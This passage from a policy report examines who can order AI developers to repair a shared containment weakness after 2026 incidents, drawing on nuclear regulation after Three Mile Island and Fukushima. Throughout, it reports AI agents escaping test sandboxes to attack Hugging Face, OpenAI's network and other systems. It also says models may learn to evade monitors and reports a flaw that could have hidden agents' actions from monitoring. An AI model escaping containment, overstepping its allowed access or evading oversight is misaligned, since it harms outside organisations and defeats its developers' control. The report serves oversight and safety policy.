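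These powers work less well for requiring the same fix from every developer. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. To demand the same fix from five developers, it would probably have to evaluate models from all five. The process can be shorter if developers cooperate, because the Commission can make commitments binding when a provider offers them in talks with the AI Office. Five developers that offered the same commitment would then have the same enforceable duty, without a new law.

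The Act focuses on models that a provider places on the European market. It is less certain how far the Act applies to a research model that its developer never releases, like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the American states can demand

State officials have much weaker powers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promised isolated tests and the developer ran tests that weren't isolated, the attorney general could sue. But each developer writes its own framework, and SB 53 gives no official the power to add a missing safeguard to all of them.

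New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports. Neither is designed to let an official order every developer to make the same technical repair.

SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, relies on private bodies. Under an early version of the bill, the attorney general would have approved organisations to certify developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. Participation was voluntary, so the plan would have rewarded developers for meeting common standards but not required them to do so.

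Federal officials have also tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

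### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

A regulator can look for a shared weakness only if it learns of the first failure. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Three of those categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the breach caused no such harm.

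The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer. An event in this category has to meet three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, since the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The third condition looks hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far from mass casualties.

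They wrote in July, before OpenAI gave its full account. That account strengthens the case on the first condition, because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network. It doesn't settle whether the agents deceived anyone, and it leaves the third condition in doubt. Of the California and New York laws, only California's could have applied, because New York's was not yet in force.

The definition is circular in practice, because a company has to know whether a model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether it must report. Often it can only find out by investigating after the report. Anthropic's intrusions raise the same problem, because Claude went through a connection that was already open, which is hard to describe as deceiving its developer.

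Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary. To decide whether other firms had the same weakness, a regulator would also need to know how the test environment was built, what instructions and incentives the model had, which safeguards were off and whether staff had seen earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to set the contents of reports and to investigate. They also propose a lower threshold, so that unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard would be enough to require a report. To reduce the burden, a company could send a simple notice first and the full report once it has dealt with the incident.

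They also criticise some state laws for restricting what an agency can share from companies' assessments of their internal models. A warning sent to an office in Illinois might therefore never reach the federal officials best placed to warn other developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the federal government its first powers designed for frontier developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain and on licensing independent verification organisations. Developers above a size threshold would have to publish and follow a framework within a year, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it.

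The very largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. That duty would begin one year after the government licensed the first organisation able to do this work. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, at the end of the 180 days, the duty would not start until about 18 months after enactment.

The bill would close part of the reporting gap. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. OpenAI's staff linked their alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July. Anthropic identified three intrusions on 24 July and would have had until 27 July, three days before it published its account. These deadlines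 assume that the events count as loss of control, which the bill does not define.

The strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but would have to show a real prospect of harm on this scale.

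The Secretary would issue the order in two steps. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, but the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence. If the developer applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, which leaves the Secretary five days after a 10 April decision to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

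The developer could not go to court until the final order was issued, except to bring constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing the case would not suspend the order. A developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The European maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. At the maximum rate, the fine for a single continuing violation of an American emergency order would reach that sum in 60 days.

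The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls like those imposed on Anthropic's models in June if such a risk was a substantial part of the reason.

### Could the government order a common repair short of an emergency?

No clause in the July text plainly gives the government this power, though several come close. The most promising is the rule on safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could try to require every framework to include verified isolation and live monitoring of hacking tests, and developers must follow their frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says frameworks must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. However, the section of the bill that creates the developers' duty and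 sets the penalties does not mention the Under Secretary's rules. Most of the items that section lists require information about how a developer manages risk and do not prescribe a safeguard. A developer could argue that the Under Secretary may decide what a framework must discuss but may not require technical repairs. Since 2024, American courts have decided such questions without deferring to the agency's reading of the law.

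Verification organisations would not fill the gap, because the bill contains no clear penalty for rejecting their advice. They could recommend corrective action, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The organisation would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was adequate, and the Under Secretary would receive the result. The fines are for failing to respond or for misleading the government. One provision mentions "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears among the rules for licensing verification organisations and probably applies to them rather than to developers.

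The Under Secretary could, however, make every very large developer undergo an extra assessment, including after a critical safety incident. This would help with an extent-of-condition review. The rules could also set minimum requirements for all assessments, so that every verification organisation checked test connections in the same way. Both powers would help the government find a shared weakness, but neither would let it require developers to fix it.

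The Secretary could use an emergency order to require a repair indirectly, by forbidding a developer to run a model unless specified safeguards were in place, and could send the same order to several developers. But each order must name a developer and its models and describe the circumstances that create the imminent danger. The four developers' known incidents caused limited damage, and a firm that had suffered no incidents would have a strong defence. Outside testers would be almost entirely unaffected, because the bill binds companies that train frontier models. A tester such as Irregular would come under it only as a licensed verification organisation or a subcontractor to one.

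The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill that Klonick criticised, contains a clearer common duty. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, with rules due 90 days after enactment. The department could also order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

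### The bill's status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. It was introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its lead author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 2 December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

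Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors aimed it at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But Trahan's 19 November outline would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by 29 November.

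Any bill this Congress has not passed lapses in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it. They could add an express power to order common repairs, but the published descriptions of Trahan's changes do not include one.

### Ortega's proposal

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, written the year before the incidents, Ortega (2025) proposes a "security-strengthening authority" that would provide the missing power. It would let a government agency make all relevant AI providers improve their safety and security procedures after an incident at one of them.

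The plan has three phases. In the preparatory phase, a provider writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier system. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, such as helping an amateur carry out a cyberattack. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. This definition covers near misses, and staff don't have to guess whether an event could lead to a disaster.

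In the rapid response phase, the provider notifies the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary. Once the danger has passed, the agency can begin what Ortega calls hardening defences. It uses its access to the model and the provider's records to investigate the root cause, and decides what other providers must change.

Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack in which a criminal uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The provider had claimed that its safeguards would prevent such misuse, but the agency finds that the criminal used a new technique to get past the filter on the system's inputs and outputs. The agency then requires other providers that have not tested for such emails to add the threat to their security cases. It also builds a set of test tasks from the attack, which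 providers must run before releasing a system, even if they have never had an incident.

He justifies this by analogy, arguing that nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms can each cause thousands of deaths in a short time, and that advanced AI may soon be able to do the same. Regulators in those fields can investigate incidents and impose or tighten safety requirements. For example, the US aviation regulator required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

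The analogy supports the general idea better than it supports the particular power. Those regulators already had authority over operators when the accidents happened, and they often acted through rules. In one of Ortega's examples, new fire safety rules for nuclear plants came in 1980, five years after the fire that prompted them. The agency he proposes could apparently turn its findings into binding instructions more directly. He does not specify what the agency would have to prove, what hearing a provider would get or how a court would review the instructions, and he leaves the test of proportionality to later research. A legislature would have to settle these points before the power could survive a legal challenge.

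The proposal also covers only systems that a provider has released to the public. Ortega notes that security cases could in principle cover internal use. Without that extension, the proposed agency would have had no clear authority over the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Providers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible in their security cases, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

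### Who can order what

The table includes powers in force, bills and proposals. Its last column concerns an order requiring every developer to fix the same weakness, including those that have had no incident.

| Authority and source of power | From whom | What it can order | Can it order a common repair? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Information, access for evaluation, risk reduction, withdrawal | Probably only after evaluating each provider's model, or by making offered commitments binding | In force |
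| California officials, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publication of a framework, compliance with it, incident reports | No | In force |
| New York officials, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures and incident reports | No clear power | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois officials, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Incident reports | No clear power | Passed |
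| Under Secretary of Commerce, FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Minimum framework contents, incident reports, extra assessments of the largest | Doubtful | Bill |
| Secretary of Commerce, FRONTIER Act | A developer named in an emergency order | Suspension or restriction of a model | Only indirectly, with a finding of imminent catastrophic risk for each developer | Bill |
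| Department of Homeland Security, AI Kill Switch Act | Companies above cost and revenue thresholds | Ability to shut systems down; slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Only for the ability to shut down | Bill |
| Agency in Ortega's proposal | All relevant providers of publicly released frontier systems | Access for investigation, changes to safety and security procedures | Yes | Research proposal |
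| White House, voluntary accord | The six signatories | Nothing enforceable | No | Voluntary |

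## Short-term and longer-term requirements in nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, already has the kind of power that Ortega proposes for AI. It used that power most fully after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Only one reactor had failed, but by the end of 1980 the NRC had set new requirements for every nuclear plant in the country, some due within months and others much later.

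### From one reactor to the whole industry

The accident began when the reactor lost its feedwater, which carries heat away from the cooling system. Two closed valves cut off the emergency supply. A relief valve also stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. About half of the fuel melted.

The NRC had good reason to look beyond this plant. Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had already been through much the same sequence without a meltdown. Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a fierce critique of the agency, says the NRC had listed that event in a routine monthly report to all plants. Errors as serious as the closed valves were not rare. Plants reported about 3,000 events in 1978, and the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979) estimated that about 1% of them, or 30, involved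 a human error that disabled a whole safety function.

The NRC's first response depended on who had designed the reactor. Five plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, which were most like the damaged plant, shut down under NRC orders and could not restart until their operators had made specified changes. Operators of plants with Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and General Electric reactors received bulletins instead, and NRC staff reviewed their replies. The NRC was still finding out how far those plants shared the damaged plant's weaknesses.

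### The short-term list

In May 1979 the NRC set up a task force of about 20 staff to work out what changes all plants should make. Its July report, NUREG-0578, recommended 23 requirements in 12 areas. The members voted on each item separately, and an item normally needed a two-thirds majority.

A measure had to provide substantial additional protection that public safety required, be specific, and be "not likely to be overturned or contradicted by continuing studies or investigations" to make the list. The last condition let the NRC act before a presidential commission and the NRC's own special inquiry had finished. The task force accepted that broader changes might later replace some of the measures.

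Some serious problems were not understood well enough for the task force to prescribe a repair, so it asked for a "short-term commitment" to a longer study or test. For example, nobody knew how reliably relief valves would close under accident conditions, so operators had to submit a test programme and schedule by January 1980 and finish the tests by July 1981.

The task force sorted the rest by how long the work would take. Category A covered mainly procedural steps, due by 1 January 1980. Category B covered design changes and new equipment, due by 1 January 1981. The task force split many requirements between the two dates so that plants had a partial safeguard while they prepared the full one.

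| Requirement | Due by 1 January 1980 | Due by 1 January 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start of backup feedwater | A working system made from ordinary control equipment | A system that meets the stricter standard for safety equipment |
| Technical adviser on each shift | Adviser on duty | Training complete |
| Technical support centre at the plant | Centre established | Centre meets all requirements |
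| Shielding that lets staff work after an accident | Design review | Changes to the plant |
| Warning that the core is not being cooled | Procedures, and a meter showing how close the coolant is to boiling | New instruments |
| Direct indication that a relief valve is open | Complete | Nothing further |

The task force thought operators could finish many Category B items early. It recommended meeting each operator to agree a schedule for its plant and to consider extra time where there was good cause. A company building a plant had 30 days from the NRC's letter to commit to the requirements. A plant awaiting its operating licence had to complete the Category A items first.

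A NUREG report has no legal force. The NRC planned to send most of the items to operators as licensing requirements, since existing regulations allowed them. Three items needed new rules, including one to fill certain reactor containments with inert gas so that hydrogen could not burn. The task force wanted those rules to take effect immediately, without the usual draft and comment period.

One of the three was contentious. If human error disabled an entire safety function, the plant would have to begin shutting down within hours and be completely cold within a day. A senior executive would then have to explain the failure at a public meeting before the NRC allowed a restart. The task force preferred this to fines, which took too long and tended to shift responsibility for catching errors from the company to the NRC. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews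 the NRC's work, disagreed. Its chairman, Carbon (1979), wrote that measures short of a shutdown might be just as effective.

### The action plan and the clarified requirements

Operators began work on the first list without knowing what else the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would ask for. In a letter, the NRC set out the requirements "established to date" and warned that the task force's longer-term work and the outside investigations could lead to more. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980.

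The longer-term programme, NUREG-0660, followed in May 1980 as an action plan with 176 items. It covered far more than equipment. The index in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* includes operator training, control room design, plant siting and emergency preparedness. It also lists tasks for the agency itself, such as strengthening enforcement, training its staff and improving its rulemaking. For emergency preparedness, a 1980 rule gave existing plants until April 1981 to produce an adequate emergency plan.

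The advisory committee had seen a draft in January 1980 and found it comprehensive but not selective. The committee thought the number of items drew attention away from the important ones, and that it could hardly judge the plan without knowing which items the staff considered most urgent. The Commission, the appointed officials who head the agency, then approved only some of the items for reactors.

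Those items appeared in November 1980 in NUREG-0737, which set out what operators had to do to comply. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history published in 2025, NUREG-0737 gave schedules, specified which plants each item applied to, explained how the NRC would review the work and clarified the technical requirements. It also changed some deadlines. Equipment for sampling coolant after an accident, due by January 1981 on the first list, became due by January 1982.

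The short-term list contained what the staff were confident about after four months. The action plan collected everything worth considering, including the agency's own failings. The clarified requirements turned selected items from the plan into work an inspector could check.

The hardest question in the longer-term programme was whether plants should be designed to withstand a melted core. The NRC gave notice in October 1980 that it was considering a rule on this, and the industry organised a programme to prepare its response. In 1985 the NRC concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk and withdrew the notice. It did adopt a narrower rule on hydrogen, which required inert gas in some types of containment and, in others, igniters to burn off hydrogen before it builds up. Plants with large dry containments were exempt because hydrogen would be less concentrated there.

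### How far the work had got by 1985

Six years after the accident, Congress still had no complete account of the programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the progress of the NRC and the plant operators. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985) recommended a one-time report covering all 176 items. The NRC delivered that report on 23 January 1987, 18 months after the audit and almost eight years after the accident.

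The share of items completed across the whole plan would have been a poor measure of how much safer the plants had become, because an item could be a valve indicator at dozens of plants or a single policy decision in Washington. Congress needed to know which items were still open, at which plants and why. A programme with staged deadlines could include a report on these details from the start, due soon after each deadline.

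### Browns Ferry and the problem of exemptions

The NRC had taken longer to respond to an earlier accident. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor because cables for main and backup systems ran close together.

The 1980 rule that Ortega cites required older plants to protect at least one set of the cables needed for a safe shutdown. They could do this, for example, with a barrier able to withstand fire for three hours, or with 20 feet of clear space plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. Many of these plants had been built without room for such separation. The NRC later granted hundreds of exemptions, and some operators relied on staff to work equipment by hand if a fire destroyed the cables.

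Many plants had complied by wrapping their cables in a material called Thermo-Lag, which performed worse in fire tests in the early 1990s than its maker had claimed. When many plants rely on the same fix, they share its flaws, and this one went unnoticed for years because plants had counted the installed material as compliance. In 2004 the NRC offered an alternative rule that let a plant base its fire protection on an analysis of its own risks. Disputes about compliance continued more than 30 years after the fire.

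Exemptions were probably unavoidable, since the rule applied one set of distances and barriers to buildings with very different layouts. But each exemption needed its own technical argument, and together they made it hard for an outsider to tell how well a given plant was protected. After Three Mile Island, the NRC faced the same problem of varied designs and dealt with part of it in advance by writing the hydrogen rule for each type of containment and discussing schedules with each operator.

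### Fukushima and a final date

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the six-reactor Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within two weeks the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had ordered a review of American rules. The review team reported in July that letting American plants run posed no imminent risk, but it made 12 groups of recommendations for improving safety.

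NRC staff then sorted the recommendations into three tiers. Tier 1 contained work that should start without unnecessary delay and for which the agency had enough skilled people. Tier 2 contained recommendations that needed more technical assessment, depended on Tier 1 or had to wait for specialists. Those in Tier 3 needed longer study. Unlike the 1979 categories, which had reflected how quickly operators could do the work, the 2011 tiers also reflected the staff's own capacity to write and review the requirements.

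The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued three orders on 12 March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster. One required plants to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool after an extreme event, first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment stored on site and finally with resources brought from off site. The industry set up two national centres to supply those resources. Another order required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools, and the third required stronger vents at certain boiling-water reactors. Operators had to submit a plan by February 2013 and finish the work within two refuelling cycles of that date or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. Tying the work to refuelling let plants install equipment while they were already shut down, and the 2016 deadline kept long refuelling cycles from delaying the work beyond that year.

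Every operating reactor complied with the gauge order by 30 June 2017, six months after the final deadline. The NRC did not report full compliance with the cooling order until 18 June 2018. In June 2013, before the vent order's deadline, the NRC replaced it with a stricter, two-phase order because staff had realised that operators might need the vents after a core had begun to melt. All 17 affected sites had complied with the new order by June 2019. The original vent requirement was on the urgent list but did not meet the 1979 condition that later study should be unlikely to overturn it.

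The NRC also asked all plants to recalculate the floods and earthquakes they might face. Its staff proposed a general rule that would have made plants prepare their emergency equipment for these new estimates. In January 2019 the Commission decided that this requirement was not necessary for adequate protection at every plant and that the staff should consider it plant by plant. It based this decision on the backfit rule, which governs when the NRC may change the requirements for a plant it has already licensed. The final rule, issued that year, made the requirements for emergency cooling and pool gauges permanent.

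### When a new requirement must be worth its cost

A backfit is a new safety requirement for something already approved or in operation. The first American backfit rule dates from 1970, but it gave the NRC no systematic way to decide which older plants needed improvement. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found no evidence that the agency had considered the question systematically before the accident. By 1983 the NRC had concluded that it was also failing to justify the new requirements it did impose, and it began to rewrite the rule.

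Under the present rule, the NRC normally has to show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant with 20 years left to run has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $20 billion. A change that halves the chance prevents an expected loss of 0.00005 × 20 × $20 billion, or $20 million. The change would pass the cost test if it cost $12 million, including lost output while the plant is shut, but not if it cost $30 million. The NRC would still have to decide whether the increase in protection was substantial.

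The NRC can require a change regardless of cost if a plant is breaking its licence or existing rules, or if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. It can also raise the level of protection it considers adequate. The first version of the revised rule, adopted in 1985, did not distinguish these cases from improvements beyond the minimum. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, and a federal appeals court sent the rule back in 1987 because the Atomic Energy Act does not let the NRC consider cost when adequate protection is at stake. The NRC adopted a corrected rule in 1988.

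Because of the exceptions, the meaning of "adequate" determines when a regulator must consider cost. A regulator could avoid considering cost altogether by calling every improvement necessary, but if it never did so, it might leave plants with a serious weakness because repairs are expensive. After Fukushima, the Commission refused to accept in advance that all the recommendations concerned adequate protection, and it told staff to justify each new requirement separately.

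### Did the requirements after 1979 cost too much?

Plant operators said in a 1981 survey that frequent new orders and heavy reporting duties distracted them from running plants safely, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report for a group that promotes energy innovation. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which got its permit in 1974, took 13.

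The accident cannot explain all of that delay. Construction costs were already rising steeply in the 1970s, and utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978. The average wait for a construction permit had risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The figures for Beaver Valley do not separate the effects of the requirements that followed the accident from those of these other pressures or the utility's own decisions.

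Devanney argues that the accident caused no detectable radiation harm to the public and that the response mostly added regulators, procedures and paperwork. He would have the companies responsible for an accident pay for it and let insurers set the safety standards. He gives no figures for the cost of the new requirements, so his article cannot show that it was disproportionate. But one of his points comes from the presidential commission, which warned that a vast body of regulations can lead companies to concentrate on meeting the rules rather than on safety.

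Later evidence supports that warning. In 1994 a consulting firm working for several utilities found that the NRC's official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. The utilities had an interest in that conclusion, but the next year the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to concentrate on the most significant safety issues. The NRC's history also acknowledges that risk studies showed many conservative requirements contributed little to safety. In 2000 the agency introduced an oversight system based more on risk and measured performance. The GAO, by contrast, had worried in 1997 that the NRC was tolerating declining performance at some plants.

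Plant performance since 1979 looks like evidence in the NRC's favour. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. Reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, so the requirements did not stop them from running well.

The absence of meltdowns is only weak evidence that the new requirements worked. About 100 reactors have operated for 47 years, or roughly 4,700 reactor-years. Devanney estimates that there has been about one release at least as large as Three Mile Island's per 4,000 reactor-years to date. At that rate, one would expect about 1.2 such accidents in 4,700 reactor-years, with about a 31% chance of none, even if the requirements had achieved nothing. The rise in output is also hard to attribute to the requirements, because plants improved their maintenance, some changed owners,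 and the industry set up its own inspection body, INPO.

The criticism is more convincing about the long programme than about the short-term list. An indicator that shows operators when a valve is open addresses a known cause of the accident, and a plant can install one without a new theory of safety. A plan with 176 items is more likely to include work of little value, as the advisory committee warned before the NRC had finished the plan. Without costs for individual items, neither side can show how much of the money was well spent.

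### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Those on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic that AI rules could adapt methods from nuclear power and similar industries. Other works pointed to large differences between the fields. AI is software, it changes very fast, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to verify what a developer is doing. There is also less agreement about the risks.

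Some of these differences don't matter for a programme like the one after Three Mile Island. The contrast between private AI companies and state-controlled nuclear technology applies mainly to nuclear weapons and the early years of nuclear development. Most American power reactors belonged to private utilities, which had commercial reasons to resist expensive changes, as AI developers do now.

Regulators could choose and divide measures for AI in almost the same way as the task force did. A check that a test machine has no open internet connection is specific, and later research is unlikely to show it was a mistake. Live monitoring could be split as the backup feedwater system was, with a person watching each test at first and a reliable automatic system later. The short-term commitment suits the problem of reckless models, since nobody yet knows how to remove their recklessness but a regulator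 could require developers to study it and report by a fixed date.

The NRC's legal authority is much harder to copy. Every operating reactor had a licence, and the NRC could attach requirements to it or order the plant to shut down. No American agency has that power over frontier developers. The backfit rule would also be hard to apply to AI. The result in the invented example depends on the yearly chance of an accident, which nuclear engineers estimate from equipment failures and decades of operating records. No comparable estimate exists for an AI model escaping a test, so a strict cost test could block useful requirements because nobody could calculate their benefit. American law also has no definition of adequate protection for AI that would let a regulator disregard cost.

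A valve indicator fitted in 1980 could stay in use for decades, so it made sense to give plants 17 months for the harder changes. In that time an AI developer may replace its leading model more than once, and a safeguard designed for the old model may not work on the new one. A requirement would therefore last longer if it applied to the test environment rather than to a particular model. The NRC could order five plants to shut down, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it, and no order could recall every copy.

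Reactors also resemble one another more than AI developers' systems do. Four companies had designed the reactors in the NRC's programme, and the agency had the designs on file, so it could write a hydrogen rule for each type of containment. An AI regulator would first have to find out how each developer builds its test environments. If it set the technical details before it knew this, it could end up granting exemptions one by one, as the NRC did after Browns Ferry.

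The security experts expected no change before a "Three Mile Island for AI." The accident at Three Mile Island did no detectable radiation harm to the public, but by July 1979 the NRC's task force had reported significant damage to the reactor's core, a physical sign that the accident could have been much worse. The AI incidents of 2026 also did limited harm, but they left no comparable sign of how much worse they could have been.

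## How to set the measures and their deadlines

A regulator that can require all developers to make the same repair must also decide what they have to do immediately and how long they have to finish the rest. Weak first steps leave people exposed until the full repair is made. If the final deadline is unrealistic, the first steps may have to last much longer than intended.

### Tests for a short-term measure

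Developers should be able to carry out a short-term measure with the staff and equipment they already have, and someone outside the company should be able to check it. The measure should create no new hazard, and the regulator should be honest about how much risk remains.

Safety precautions can create new risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that wrongly telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to doubt whether the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to instruct the model not to use the internet rather than make claims about what it can reach. Monitoring during training can also cause problems. A model that loses rewards whenever a monitor reacts may learn to evade the monitor, so Anthropic had to modify its monitor before using it in training.

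Developers could carry out four measures soon after a containment failure. The easiest is an inventory of every route from a test machine to anything beyond it. The inventory has to include internal services, since OpenAI's agents got out through a software server. An inspector can check it against network logs, but it cannot reveal unknown flaws. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its research systems in September, they found unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

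A regulator could also limit high-risk tests, for example by forbidding developers to switch off a model's safeguards in any environment that has not passed an isolation check. This requires no new technology, but a long ban would keep developers and governments from learning what new models can do. Partial limits reduce that problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of restrictions for models already on sale, from blocking particular users or capping the number of requests to withdrawing the model.

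Live monitoring requires more resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. After the most serious alarms, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored models use. A developer with a fixed supply of computing would therefore lose about a sixth of its model's work, since work that took 100 units of computing would now take 120. An inspector could test such a system by staging a forbidden action and timing the response. Some risk would remain here too. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The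 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The last candidate is prompt notice to the regulator and to anyone affected. It lets others look for the same weakness, though it does little to make the reporting developer's own tests safer. Notices that describe an unrepaired flaw should stay confidential until there is a fix, because they would otherwise help attackers. All notices need a standard format, because there may be many of them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

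### Tests for a longer-term measure

A longer-term measure should remove the cause of the failure, have milestones that show whether a developer is on track, and be open to revision when better evidence arrives. Containment failures have at least two causes, gaps in the barrier and a model that will exploit them, so one measure is unlikely to be enough.

A tested containment standard would address the barrier. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers already include much of what the standard would need. The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. The model to be tested first examines the environment for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for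 another way to finish it. The milestones could be a written standard, an attempt by outsiders to break each developer's environment, repairs, and a second attempt.

Such a standard would need regular revision because developers depend on software they do not control. During its September exercise, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A developer who had installed every available update could still have had the flaw.

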